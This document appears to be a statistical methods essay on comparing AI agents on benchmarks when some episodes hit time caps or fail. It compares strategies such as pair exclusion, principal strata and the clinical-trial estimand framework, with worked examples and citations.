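Drug trials have long had this problem. Patients stop taking a drug because of side effects, switch to another drug or die, and they may do so more often under one treatment. Drug regulators and companies have agreed on a framework for such cases, known as the ICH E9(R1) addendum, which the US FDA published as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). It defines an intercurrent event as something that happens after treatment starts and affects what the measurements mean or whether they exist. The estimand has to specify how the analysis will handle each kind of event, along with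 the treatments, the patients, the outcome and the summary statistic.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* applies this to agents and lists both exhausted budgets and infrastructure failures as intercurrent events. Under the addendum's definitions, they would probably fall into separate categories. A patient stopping a drug is an intercurrent event, while a patient withdrawing from the study results in missing data. Exhausting a budget that is part of the test resembles stopping the drug, and a random server outage is closer to withdrawing from the study.

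The addendum describes five strategies. Under a *composite* strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome. For example, a patient who stops treatment because the drug is toxic counts as not successfully treated. The all-launched difference treats capped episodes this way.

Under a *treatment policy* strategy, the trial uses the patient's outcome whether or not the event occurred. The equivalent for agents is to grade whatever state an episode left behind. Buchanan and colleagues do this for timeouts on Terminal-Bench, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass. Zhang and colleagues use the composite rule, so an episode that times out counts as a failure even if its work passes the tests. Four EvoX episodes and six Pi episodes timed out with passing work. If those were graded as passes, both harnesses would have 392 successes and EvoX would lose its lead. A treatment policy strategy is impossible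 when no outcome exists, as when a patient has died or a crashed container leaves nothing to grade.

A *hypothetical* strategy concerns what would have happened without the event, and the no-cap difference is an example. The addendum calls for a precise scenario, because a phrase such as "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. "If the agent had not run out of time" is just as vague, since it could mean a longer limit, a faster server or an agent that needs fewer steps. *EverydayBench* (2026) comes close to a hypothetical strategy by repeating every interrupted attempt until one finishes. But it allows 3,000 seconds per turn, and a retry under the same limit gives the agent another chance to finish quickly without showing how a slow run would have ended.

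A *while-on-treatment* strategy uses only what happened before the event. It suits outcomes that build up over time, such as side effects, better than it suits success, because a partial solution usually gets no credit.

A *principal stratum* strategy compares treatments only among patients defined by whether they would have the event under each treatment, such as those who would complete either one. The both-finished difference is the nearest equivalent.

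The own-finished difference doesn't correspond to any of the five. The addendum warns against the equivalent comparison in clinical trials, between patients who had no event on the new drug and patients who had none on the control. The two groups may contain different kinds of patients, so the comparison mixes the effect of the drug with differences between the patients.

### From patients to tasks

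*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) introduced principal strata, which group patients by what would happen to them under each treatment instead of by what did happen under the one they received. With two treatments and one event, there are four groups: patients who would have the event under both treatments, under neither, under only the first, or under only the second. The treatment a patient receives cannot change the patient's group, so a comparison of treatments within a group is fair.

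Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, uses an invented trial to show what goes wrong otherwise. The trial's outcome is quality of life, and some patients die before anyone can measure it.

| Share of patients | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | 600 | dies |
| 20% | dies | 800 |
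| 20% | dies | dies |

The treatment saves more patients than it kills, and it raises quality of life by 200 for the only group that survives either way. But survivors average 700 with treatment and 750 without it, because the treated survivors include many frail patients whom the treatment kept alive. Comparing survivors therefore makes the treatment appear to lower quality of life. One-sided exclusion causes the same problem by dropping episodes that reach the cap, as this comparison drops patients who die.

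In the 200-task example, the corresponding groups are the 118 tasks that both conditions finished, the 52 that only A finished, the 2 that only B finished and the 28 that neither finished. An evaluator of agents can count these groups directly by running both conditions on every task. In an ordinary drug trial, each patient receives one treatment and the outcome under the other remains unknown, so Rubin has to infer the groups from assumptions or from measurements taken before treatment.

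A patient in Rubin's table either would or would not survive a treatment, but agents are random, so an agent may finish a task on one run and not on the next. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested this on four scientific tasks, with time limits of 5, 10 or 20 minutes. They ran each of 432 configurations five times per task. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished and others did not. On one task, predicting how RNA molecules fold, the share was 72%.

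The 118 tasks are the ones the agents happened to finish under both conditions in this pair of runs. Another pair of runs would give a somewhat different set, even with the same agents and cap, so the both-finished set only approximates a principal stratum.

It still has an exact definition. For a given task, let *f*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A finishes and *s*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it succeeds if it finishes, and define *f*<sub>B</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> in the same way. Let "mean" stand for the average over all tasks. If the two runs on a task are independent, then with enough tasks the three measurable differences approach

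all-launched = mean(*f*<sub>B</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>A</sub>)

own-finished = mean(*f*<sub>B</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub>) / mean(*f*<sub>B</sub>) − mean(*f*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>A</sub>) / mean(*f*<sub>A</sub>)

both-finished = mean(*f*<sub>A</sub>*f*<sub>B</sub>(*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>)) / mean(*f*<sub>A</sub>*f*<sub>B</sub>).

The own-finished difference weights each task by *f*<sub>B</sub> in B's success rate and by *f*<sub>A</sub> in A's. If A usually finishes a hard task and B rarely does, the task counts much more against A than against B. The both-finished difference gives each task the same weight, *f*<sub>A</sub>*f*<sub>B</sub>, in both rates. A task that each condition finishes half the time therefore counts a quarter as much as one that both always finish.

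Equal weights do not make the runs comparable, because *s*<sub>B</sub> describes only the runs that B finished, and these may be its luckier ones. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* illustrates this kind of selection with a coin. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time with or without a tool, and happens to call the tool in exactly those runs that succeed. If the evaluator keeps only the pairs in which the agent called the tool, the success rate is 100% in the runs with the tool and 50% in the matching runs without it. The useless tool appears to add 50 percentage points, even though both runs in each pair share the same task. If the same coin toss decided both runs of a pair, the apparent effect would be zero. Finishing can select runs in the same way, and the size of the bias depends on how the two runs in a pair are linked.

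### Matching the difference to the decision

For someone choosing an agent to use under the same cap, the all-launched difference is usually the right one to estimate. It covers every task, and users who need a solved task get nothing from an episode that timed out. In the example, this difference favors A.

Its weakness is that it treats no result and a wrong result as equally bad. A gave 80 wrong results and B gave 40. If wrong results do damage, as when someone installs a faulty repair, B could be the better choice despite solving fewer tasks. The addendum makes a related point about composite outcomes, which is that the score given to an event has to reflect what the event means for the patient. An evaluator can address this by reporting successes, wrong results and unfinished episodes separately for each condition.

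Own-finished success rates are also useful to a user deciding how far to trust a finished result. The rate is 66.7% for B and 52.9% for A. Subtracting one from the other does not give the effect of switching from A to B, because each rate describes only the results that one agent delivers.

The both-finished difference suits evaluators who want to compare the quality of completed work, or who lost some episodes to faults unrelated to the agents. Evaluators should report it, like any principal stratum result, with the share of cases it covers, here 118 of 200 tasks, or 59%. The difference is a poor guide for choosing an agent for new work, because a user with a new task doesn't know whether both agents would finish it. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* repeats a similar objection by the statisticians Stensrud and Dukes, that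 nobody can observe a patient's stratum when choosing a treatment.

A partial remedy is the run-in period used in drug trials, where patients try the treatment before the comparison starts and only those who tolerate it continue. Similarly, an evaluator could first run A and B several times on each task, keep the tasks that both usually finish, and then compare A and B on those tasks in fresh runs. The choice of tasks would then no longer depend on luck in the scored runs. However, the fresh runs could still hit the cap, and the result would apply only to tasks that both usually finish.

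The no-cap difference is the best target when the test's cap is tighter than the limits users will face, or when the cap was only a safeguard. It is also the hardest to obtain, because it requires longer runs or assumptions about them.

One study can use different strategies for different events, and the addendum allows for this. For example, Zhang and colleagues drop a pair from all six harnesses if any trial was invalid, but count a timeout as a failure. Readers need to be able to tell which rule produced the number. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) proposes stating the estimand for each pair of agents, checking that they have enough comparable results, and naming a winner only if the gap is convincingly large. A lead of two successes in 691, which disappears under another reasonable rule for timeouts, is hard to call a win.

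### When the outcome is a cost or a rule violation

An unfinished episode counted as a failure has a natural score of zero, but it has no natural score when the outcome is the number of steps needed to solve a task. If an agent reaches a cap of 100 steps without a solution, recording 100 understates the number it needed, and recording zero makes it look like the most efficient agent. The agent might also never solve the task, in which case there is no true number to record.

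Rubin objects to filling in such values. Giving a dead patient a quality-of-life score of zero assumes that we know how to trade a poor life against death, and he thinks we do not. He illustrates this with a version of his trial in which all four groups are the same size. The treatment then has no effect on overall survival but still adds 200 points for the group that always survives. With zeros for the dead, the effects in the four groups are +200, +600, −800 and 0, which average to zero, so a score the analyst made up hides the only measurable benefit.

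The evaluator can always measure the cost an agent ran up before it stopped, which shows what the agent will cost to run. The cost on jointly solved tasks instead shows how economically the agent reaches a solution. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 27 models on 191 tasks. Its overall averages include failed runs, and its matched comparisons use only tasks that both models solved.

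Comparing two models on all tasks and comparing them only on tasks both solved can favor different models. Over all 191 tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro made more tool calls per run than its sibling MiMo-V2.6-Flash, with weighted averages of 44.6 and 41.7. On the 102 tasks that both solved, Pro made fewer, with 28.5 calls to Flash's 33.1. Someone paying for every run would care about the averages over all tasks, and Liu and colleagues note that the matched figures don't explain behavior in failed runs.

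Rule violations pose another problem. In the 200-task example, suppose the outcome is whether the agent deleted a file it was told to keep. Counting every unfinished episode as a violation would add 80 violations for B and 30 for A, none of which anyone observed. The FDA addendum's composite strategy makes sense when the event itself is bad for the patient, but running out of steps doesn't mean the agent deleted the file. Amar's first version logged failed calls to the model as broken rules, which is the same kind of mistake.

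Counting only the violations in the log has the opposite bias. An agent that stops early has less time to break a rule, so a condition whose episodes crash at step 5 will look very safe.

The while-on-treatment strategy fits better here. A drug trial may measure the risk of a side effect while patients are taking the drug, and an evaluator can likewise report violations per 100 steps up to the point where each episode stopped. The addendum advises particular care if the event that ends treatment is more common under one treatment, and recommends reporting when these events occurred. This advice also applies to agents. If agents mostly delete files while tidying up at the end of a task, a condition whose episodes rarely get that far will have a low rate of violations per step, even if its agent would have deleted files carelessly.

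## Excluding the whole pair: what it corrects and the bias that remains

Excluding the whole pair leaves both conditions with the same tasks. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two identical agents, A and B, run on a benchmark in which half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Each agent solves 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, so each would solve 50% overall. All of A's episodes finish, but a faulty server kills a random half of B's episodes on hard tasks.

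| Treatment of B's killed episodes | A | B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50.0% | 47.5% | −2.5 |
| Drop them from B only | 50.0% | 63.3% | +13.3 |
| Drop the whole pair | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.0 |

The agents are identical, so the true difference in success rate is zero, and only pair exclusion gives that result. Dropping the killed episodes from B alone leaves B with an easier set of tasks than A. Pair exclusion removes the same tasks from A, which makes its set equally easy. Both success rates are then too high for the benchmark as a whole, but the errors cancel in the difference.

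They cancel because the server killed episodes regardless of how well they were going, and because switching from A to B had the same effect (none) on easy and hard tasks. Real comparisons often lack one or both of these features.

### The successes that pair exclusion discards

In the 200-task example, pair exclusion cuts B's lead from the 13.7 points of one-sided exclusion to 1.7. But if the unfinished episodes all hit a cap that is part of the test, the evaluator usually wants the all-launched difference, which is −5.0. A simple identity links it to the both-finished difference:

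all-launched difference =

(share of tasks both finished × both-finished difference)

− (share only A finished × A's success rate on those tasks)

+ (share only B finished × B's success rate on those tasks).

Tasks that neither condition finished add nothing, because both score zero on them. With the numbers from the example:

| Tasks | Share of all 200 | Result on these tasks | Contribution to B − A |
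|---|---|---|---|
| Both finished (118) | 59% | B ahead by 1.7 points | +1.0 |
| Only A finished (52) | 26% | A solved 23.1% | −6.0 |
| Only B finished (2) | 1% | B solved none | 0.0 |
| Neither finished (28) | 14% | No successes | 0.0 |
| Total | 100% | | −5.0 |

In counts, pair exclusion keeps B's two extra successes on the shared tasks and discards A's 12 successes on tasks that B never finished.

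The difference after pair exclusion is therefore 6.7 points more favorable to B than the all-launched difference. The 12 discarded successes account for 6.0 of those points. The other 0.7 comes from dividing B's two extra successes by 118 tasks instead of 200.

The size of the error depends mainly on how many successes the dropped pairs contained, which can't be inferred from the number of unfinished episodes. If A had failed all 52 of the tasks that only it finished, the all-launched difference would have been +1.0, close to the +1.7 from pair exclusion. If A had solved 30 of the 52, the all-launched difference would have been −14.0. Pair exclusion gives +1.7 in both cases because it drops all 52 tasks.

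The error usually favors the condition that finishes less often, since the other condition then has more unmatched successes to lose.

If a server outage had ended the same episodes, −5.0 would be the wrong target, because using it would blame B for the outage. The evaluator would want the uninterrupted difference, which is the difference if every episode had run to its own end. When caps are the only interruptions, this is the no-cap difference. Nobody observed it, so how well pair exclusion estimates it depends on which tasks and runs went missing.

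### How finishing selects tasks and runs

Medical researchers face a similar problem when records are incomplete. In *Adjusting for Selection Bias Due to Missing Eligibility Criteria*, Benz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) wanted to estimate the effects of weight-loss surgery from health records, but some patients lacked the blood-sugar or weight measurements needed to tell whether they were eligible for the study. Analysts almost always drop such patients, which unintentionally changes the estimand.

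Benz and colleagues distinguish two sources of bias. The first is that the treatment may work better or worse than average for the patients who remain. The second is conditioning on a collider, a variable that two other variables both influence. Selecting cases this way can make those two variables look related when they are not. Both sources have a counterpart in agent comparisons, where excluding pairs may leave an unrepresentative set of tasks and unrepresentative runs of a given task.

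Take the tasks first. When the two runs on a task are independent, pair exclusion counts the task in proportion to *f*<sub>A</sub>*f*<sub>B</sub>, the product of the two probabilities of finishing. Dividing by the average product gives a weight that averages 1:

*w* = *f*<sub>A</sub>*f*<sub>B</sub> / mean(*f*<sub>A</sub>*f*<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose for the moment that an unfinished run would have succeeded as often as a finished run of the same task under the same condition. Then the error has a compact form:

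both-finished difference − uninterrupted difference = Cov(*w*, effect),

where the effect is B's success rate minus A's on a given task, and the covariance runs over tasks. Here is an invented benchmark in which B's change helps only on long tasks:

| Half of the tasks | A finishes | B finishes | *f*<sub>A</sub>*f*<sub>B</sub> | Weight | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0 points |
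| Long | 50% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.33 | +20 points |

The uninterrupted difference is +10 points, but pair exclusion gives +3.3 because the long tasks make up half of the benchmark and only a sixth of the retained pairs. This matters when testing a better memory system or planner, since such changes are meant to help on the tasks that pair exclusion mostly removes. The bias works against B here but favored B in the 200-task example, so its direction isn't fixed.

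Selection among runs can do more damage. As in the earlier coin example, it can create a lead from nothing. Suppose that on one task A always finishes and succeeds half the time. B also succeeds half the time, but in the other half it keeps trying until it hits the cap. Out of 100 pairs of independent runs, we would expect this:

| | B succeeds | B hits the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 25 | 25 |
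| **A fails** | 25 | 25 |

Both conditions solved the task 50 times, so the true difference is zero. Pair exclusion drops the right-hand column. In the 50 pairs that remain, B succeeded every time and A succeeded 25 times, so B appears to be 50 percentage points better. Running the task a thousand times would give the same 50-point gap with a smaller standard error.

This happens when an agent tests its own work and submits only if the tests pass. In one prompt, Wiedmann and colleagues told the agent not to submit unless its own check was convincing. An agent that obeyed would turn many of its wrong answers into unfinished episodes, but the instruction had little effect. Without a dedicated checking tool, the share of runs in which the agent compared its work against reference data rose only from 19% to 22%, and in about three quarters of runs the agent checked only the format of the answer.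 A harness that enforced the rule would presumably have a larger effect.

The selection doesn't have to be complete to matter. If only some of B's failing runs hit the cap and the rest end with a wrong answer, the false lead is smaller:

| Share of B's failing runs that hit the cap | B's unfinished episodes | Apparent lead of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | +50.0 points |
| 50% | 25% | +16.7 points |
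| 20% | 10% | +5.6 points |
| 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Losing one episode in ten is enough to create a lead of more than five points between equally good agents. If A left episodes unfinished in the same way as B, both success rates would rise equally and the bias would cancel. The bias is therefore a bigger concern when the change being tested affects how an agent decides to stop than when it only rewrites, say, a tool's description.

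### When pair exclusion is sound

In *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments*, the economists Bai, Liu and colleagues (2023) work out the conditions for trials in which researchers pair similar people, treat one member of each pair at random and later lose track of some participants. Two independent runs of one task correspond to two participants who match on every characteristic used to pair them. Their formula for what remains after dropping incomplete pairs has the same weights as above.

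Translated to agents, pair exclusion gives the uninterrupted difference if two conditions hold:

1. Within each task and condition, whether a run finishes is unrelated to whether it would succeed.
2. Either the effect or the product *f*<sub>A</sub>*f*<sub>B</sub> is the same on every task.

If the first assumption holds and the second does not, pair exclusion still gives a real effect, which is an average of the effects on individual tasks with more weight on those that both conditions tend to finish. If the first assumption fails, the result generally isn't an average effect over any set of tasks, because it also reflects luck in which runs finished.

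The second condition is stricter than necessary, because the effect and the weight can both vary as long as they are uncorrelated across tasks. The product of the two finishing rates could also stay constant while the rates themselves vary, but only if A's rate is inversely proportional to B's across tasks. Long tasks tend to slow every agent down, so evaluators shouldn't count on this.

Bai and colleagues give a case in which the weighted average has a clear meaning. Suppose the short tasks always finish under both conditions, and the long tasks finish only under A. Pair exclusion then keeps all of the short tasks and none of the long ones, so the weighted average is the average effect on short tasks. An evaluator can report this result as long as they state that it applies to short tasks.

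The first condition rarely holds for caps. An agent typically reaches a step limit because it has not found the solution, so reaching it is evidence about how the run was going.

Even an equipment fault that strikes at a random moment is more likely to hit a long episode than a short one. In the robot study by Chen and colleagues, failed episodes lasted about 1.8 times as long as successful ones, so a rare fault that was equally likely in any second would be about 1.8 times as likely to hit a failed episode. Pairing corrects for the part of the difference in length that comes from harder tasks taking longer, but not for the part that comes from bad runs taking longer than good runs of the same task. The first condition is most plausible for faults that stop an episode before the agent has done anything, such as a container failing to start.

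An evaluator can test part of this with the finished episodes. In the 200-task example, A did much worse on the tasks that only it finished than on the shared ones. B's unfinished episodes therefore came disproportionately from hard tasks, and pair exclusion can be right only if the effect is unrelated to that difficulty. The test cannot detect selection of runs, because A's result on a task is independent evidence about the task but not about whether B's particular run was going well when it stopped.

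With repeated runs, the evaluator can remove the task weights by averaging each condition's finished runs within a task, taking the difference between conditions, and giving every task equal weight. For the benchmark with short and long tasks, this gives the correct +10. Weighting each retained pair by 1/(*f*<sub>A</sub>*f*<sub>B</sub>) has the same aim. Benz and colleagues use such weights, called inverse probability weights, for patients with missing records.

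Both methods require every task to finish at least sometimes under each condition. On the RNA-folding task in the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, 6.7% of configurations finished none of their five runs, and weighting cannot recover them. Both methods also leave the selection of runs uncorrected unless the log records whatever made some runs both slower and worse.

### The dispute over dropping pairs

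Experimenters who study people have given contradictory advice on excluding whole pairs for more than two decades, and Bai and colleagues collect the main positions. King and co-authors (2007) and Bruhn and McKenzie (2009) present exclusion as an advantage of paired designs. They argue that if people drop out for reasons captured by the matching variables, removing their partners may protect against bias. Glennerster and Takavarasha (2013) warn that removing partners may increase bias. Donner and Klar (2000) consider it unavoidable and a weakness of pairing. The last two sources both recommend larger groups of similar participants instead of pairs.

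Bai and colleagues find limited support for the claim that pair exclusion is protective. Dropout that depends only on the matching variables satisfies the first condition above, but pair exclusion then gives a weighted average, which is not generally the average effect for everyone in the study. Keeping the partners, as one-sided exclusion does, gives the correct average effect whenever dropout is unrelated to outcomes across the whole study. The paper's conditions for pair exclusion are stricter, so whenever those hold, keeping the partners works too. Bai and colleagues recommend keeping the partners in the main analysis unless the researcher specifically wants the weighted average. Matching in larger groups doesn't solve the problem, because the usual analysis produces a similar weighted average.

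This advice carries over poorly to agents. It relies on finishing being unrelated to success across the whole benchmark, but hard tasks both take longer and fail more often. The paper's list of sufficient conditions also omits the case where the effect is the same on every task, which matters a great deal here. In that case, the paper's formula gives the right answer for pair exclusion because the weights average to 1. One-sided exclusion can still be far off, as in the opening example with the faulty server, where it was wrong by 13.3 points.

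The most important case of a constant effect is a change that does nothing on any task. If finishing is also unrelated to success within each task, pair exclusion gives an estimated effect of zero on average, however unevenly the two conditions finish. One-sided exclusion can show a large gain on the same data. Pair exclusion therefore protects against mistaking a different mix of tasks for an improvement, even where it gives the wrong size for a real improvement.

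One-sided exclusion sometimes distorts the difference less than pair exclusion does. If both conditions finish each task at the same rate *f*, and the first condition holds, one-sided exclusion weights tasks by *f* and pair exclusion weights them by *f*². Bai and colleagues say that pair exclusion "doubles down" on dropout in this case. Suppose half the tasks always finish and show no effect, and the other half finish 50% of the time and show an effect of 20 points. The uninterrupted difference is 10 points, but one-sided exclusion gives 6.7 and pair exclusion gives 4.0. Neither method is always closer to the truth, and Bai and colleagues construct examples in which each is closer.

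Fukumoto (2022), in *Nonignorable Attrition in Pairwise Randomized Experiments*, recommends the opposite, deleting the whole pair when either participant is missing. Attrition is the loss of participants, and it is nonignorable when it is related to the missing outcomes in a way that the analysis can't account for. Fukumoto shows that under nonignorable attrition, deleting only the missing participants gives a biased estimate, and deleting their partners too can also give a biased one. He prefers deleting the pair because the result is more precise and easier to interpret as a causal effect.

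The two papers reach different conclusions partly because their samples are formed differently. Fukumoto's participants enter the study already paired, while those of Bai and colleagues enter individually and are then matched by the researchers. For this reason, Bai and colleagues caution that the results are not directly comparable. A benchmark looks more like Fukumoto's setting, since the evaluator picks a task and then runs it under both conditions. The title of a 2026 paper on pairwise experiments with independent attrition, *Don't Drop the Singletons*, suggests that the debate continues.

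Whether the partners of missing participants are dropped or kept can matter even when few participants are missing. Bai and colleagues reanalyzed a trial of insurance for small businesses in Egypt that began with 2,961 clients in matched pairs. On average, 1.4% of the results were missing. Switching between dropping and keeping the partners changed the estimated effects by an average of 15.6%. For household consumption, which had no missing results, both methods gave the same estimate. Several of the effects were small, so modest changes were large in percentage terms, and Bai and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

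Analysts can also exclude pairs without intending to. A common method is to regress the outcome on the condition with a pair fixed effect, which is a separate baseline for each pair. Bai and colleagues show that this gives exactly the same estimate as dropping every incomplete pair. The same happens when analysts regress agent success on condition with a fixed effect for each task, if each condition runs each task once.

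With many runs per task, split equally between the conditions, the regression instead weights each task by the harmonic mean of *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub>, according to their formula for larger groups. A task that both conditions finish half the time then counts half as much as one that both always finish, rather than a quarter as much.

### Which agent runs go missing

Published results suggest that unfinished episodes are not a random sample. If they were, most of these concerns would have little practical importance. *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional computer work by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), asks agents to produce files such as financial workbooks, 3D models and animations. Each run may last up to five hours, after which the harness stops the agent and the usual grader scores whatever files exist. Runs that reach the limit can therefore be compared with the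 others, which an all-or-nothing rule would prevent.

Overall, 3.8% of runs reached the cap. They scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, against 33.2 for runs that ended earlier. Some of this gap reflects harder tasks, as the breakdown by difficulty shows:

| Difficulty tier | Score of other runs | Score of capped runs | Gap in points | Runs that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 48.6 | 39.2 | 9.4 | 3.1% |
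| Full-Spectrum | 25.9 | 17.7 | 8.2 | 3.2% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 7.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 6.4% |

Runs hit the cap twice as often on the hardest tier as on the easiest. Within each tier, capped runs still score lower, though by less than the overall gap of 12.5 points. The remaining gap could come from harder tasks within a tier, worse runs of the same task, or both. Excluding the whole pair would correct for the harder tasks but not for the worse runs. On the easiest tier, capped runs earn about four fifths of the usual score.

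The cap also affects harnesses differently:

| Harness | Score of other runs | Score of capped runs | Gap in points | Runs that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 29.3 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | 40.1 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 4.5% |
| Terminus | 35.8 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 4.4% |
| Codex | 36.8 | 35.1 | 1.7 | 2.0% |
| OpenHands | 21.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.3% |

The harnesses ran different models and some attempted only the Linux tasks, so these rows are not a clean comparison. Because cap rates are low, some of the capped scores are also based on very few runs. Still, the gap in score between capped and other runs is 1.7 points for Codex and 35.8 for Terminus. Dropping the capped runs would raise Terminus's average score by 1.6 points and Codex's by less than 0.1. With so few capped runs, the resulting bias would matter only in a close comparison.

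Unfinished runs were much more common in the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, where 19.3% of runs timed out before submitting an answer. The share that finished ranged from 61.7% on RNA folding to 95.3% on a multiple-choice astronomy test. Unfinished runs received no score, so any average covers only finished runs.

This made some agents appear to do worse with more time in a study by Wiedmann and colleagues, where agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models. On three of the four tasks, the researchers scored each agent from 0, for doing no better than its language model alone, to 1, for matching the specialist model. When they raised the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes, agents built on the smallest language model finished more often but scored 0.067 lower on average.

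The drop may have occurred because the longer limit let weak runs finish that the shorter one would have cut off. To check, Wiedmann and colleagues kept only configurations with at least one finished run under every time limit, which is a form of pair exclusion. The drop shrank from 0.067 to 0.045. When they required at least three finished runs under each limit, it disappeared, with averages of 0.81 at 5 minutes and 0.82 at 20. They conclude that part of the drop was a selection effect.

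That is probably right, but the strictest comparison also kept only the configurations that reliably finish within five minutes. Extra time may be harmless for them but still hurt the others. Pair exclusion can't separate these explanations because it removes selection bias and changes the population at the same time.

Exclusion doesn't remove every surprising drop. On the task of estimating how far light from galaxies has shifted toward red, agents without extra information also did worse with more time. Their average *R*² (1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the mean) fell from −0.43 to −0.71. Among configurations with finished runs under all three time limits, it still fell, from −0.44 to −0.77.

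Calls to a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, as many did in a trial by Johnson and Lee (2026), *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*. They randomly assigned 1,199 instructions to six groups, five of which shortened the prompt in different ways, and measured the cost of the answers. The trial was not a paired comparison or a test of agents, because each instruction went to only one group and needed a single call to the model. The first 358 calls succeeded and the other 841 failed, mostly because the account had run out of credit.

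Every group kept between 59 and 61 results, a nearly perfect balance. But the surviving instructions differed greatly from the original set:

| | All 1,199 | The 358 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Average prompt length in tokens | 179.6 | 76.0 |
| Survival among the shortest third | | 69.3% |
| Survival among the middle third | | 18.7% |
| Survival among the longest third | | 1.5% |
| Instructions for breaking a job into parts | 13.3% | 44.4% |

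The remaining instructions include all 159 "breakdown" instructions, all 23 "execution" instructions and 176 of the 707 "implementation" instructions, but none from the other four types. Those three types come first alphabetically, which suggests that the software worked through a sorted list until the money ran out. Shuffling the list beforehand would have left something close to a random sample.

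The empty account stopped calls regardless of group, so the comparison among the calls that succeeded is fair. However, those calls mostly had short prompts, and the effect of shortening a prompt may well depend on its original length. Johnson and Lee therefore limit their main conclusions to the successful calls. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2023), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, draw the same distinction between effects for the people who remain in a study and effects for everyone who entered it. They also show that the most common test for attrition bias does not, in general, test whether the comparison is valid.

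Losing equally many runs from each condition would not have made the comparison fair. Suppose A and B each have 100 runs, would succeed in half of their runs on every task, and leave 20% unfinished. A's unfinished runs were all about to succeed when the cap stopped them, and B's were all stuck in loops. A then has 30 successes among 80 finished runs, and B has 50 among 80. Pair exclusion shows B ahead by 25 points, although both conditions finish equally often and would do equally well without the cap. In the trial by Johnson and Lee, the reason to trust the comparison among finished runs is that the others were lost because of an empty account, which had no connection to how the model was answering.

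## Sample size and precision after exclusion

Pair exclusion also costs data. A task leaves the comparison if any one of its episodes is unfinished, so the loss grows with the number of conditions. Let *u* be the share of episodes that do not finish under each condition. If finishing under one condition is independent of finishing under the others, a task survives a comparison of *K* conditions with probability

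(1 − *u*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

| Unfinished per condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 74% |
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 53% |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 26% |

If the rates differ, the evaluator multiplies the separate finishing rates. In the 200-task example, A finished 85% of its episodes and B finished 60%, which gives an estimate of 51%, or 102 tasks. The actual number was 118, because A and B tended to leave the same tasks unfinished. If their unfinished tasks had not overlapped, only 90 tasks would have remained. At most 120 could have remained, because B finished only 120.

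The order of the runs affects how much the unfinished tasks in A and B overlap. If an evaluator runs all of A and then all of B, two short outages will probably hit different tasks. Running a task's two episodes back to back makes it more likely that one outage interrupts both. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, used this schedule to compare five versions of a small coding agent, varying which version went first.

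Running each task several times increases the loss if every run has to finish. With *r* runs per condition and two conditions, a task survives with probability (1 − *u*)<sup>2*r*</sup>. If 10% of episodes are unfinished, three runs per condition leave 53% of tasks, the same as six conditions with one run each, because six episodes have to finish in both cases.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared two gates, which check a banking agent's actions before they take effect, using three runs per gate on each of 90 tasks. Of the 540 episodes, 14 (2.6%) had unknown outcomes. The formula gives 76.9 complete tasks, and the study had 77. The 14 unknown outcomes were spread across 13 tasks, so keeping only complete tasks also excluded 64 known outcomes.

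The planned significance test required all 90 tasks to be complete, so Khatchadourian did not run it. Even if each episode had just a one-in-a-thousand chance of going missing, the chance of getting all 540 episodes would be only 58%.

When *u* is low, the share of tasks lost is close to *K* times *u*. *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of managing an agent's memory on psychological tasks, using the same random seeds for each. Its main analysis covered 1,725 planned episodes, of which 7 did not complete. Each of the 7 belonged to a different set of five matched episodes, so excluding those sets removed 35 episodes and left 1,690.

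An evaluator with many conditions can keep more tasks by applying the exclusion to two conditions at a time, but the differences between conditions then no longer add up. Khatchadourian also ran the banking agent without either gate, and the three two-way comparisons cover 77, 75 and 78 tasks. The typed-choice gate, which picks from fixed options, trails the generative gate by 3.0 points, and the generative gate trails the ungated agent by 15.1. These differences sum to 18.1 points, but the direct comparison between the typed-choice gate and the ungated agent gives 20.1.

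### Why discordant pairs carry the test

The number of tasks left after exclusion overstates the evidence about which condition is better, because McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, which are the tasks where one condition succeeded and the other failed. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) therefore treats the number of discordant pairs as the effective sample size.

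For the 200-task example, the formulas from the first section give:

| | All launched pairs | After pair exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 200 | 118 |
| Only A succeeded | 20 | 8 |
| Only B succeeded | 10 | 10 |
| Discordant pairs | 30 | 18 |
| B − A, in points | −5.0 | +1.7 |
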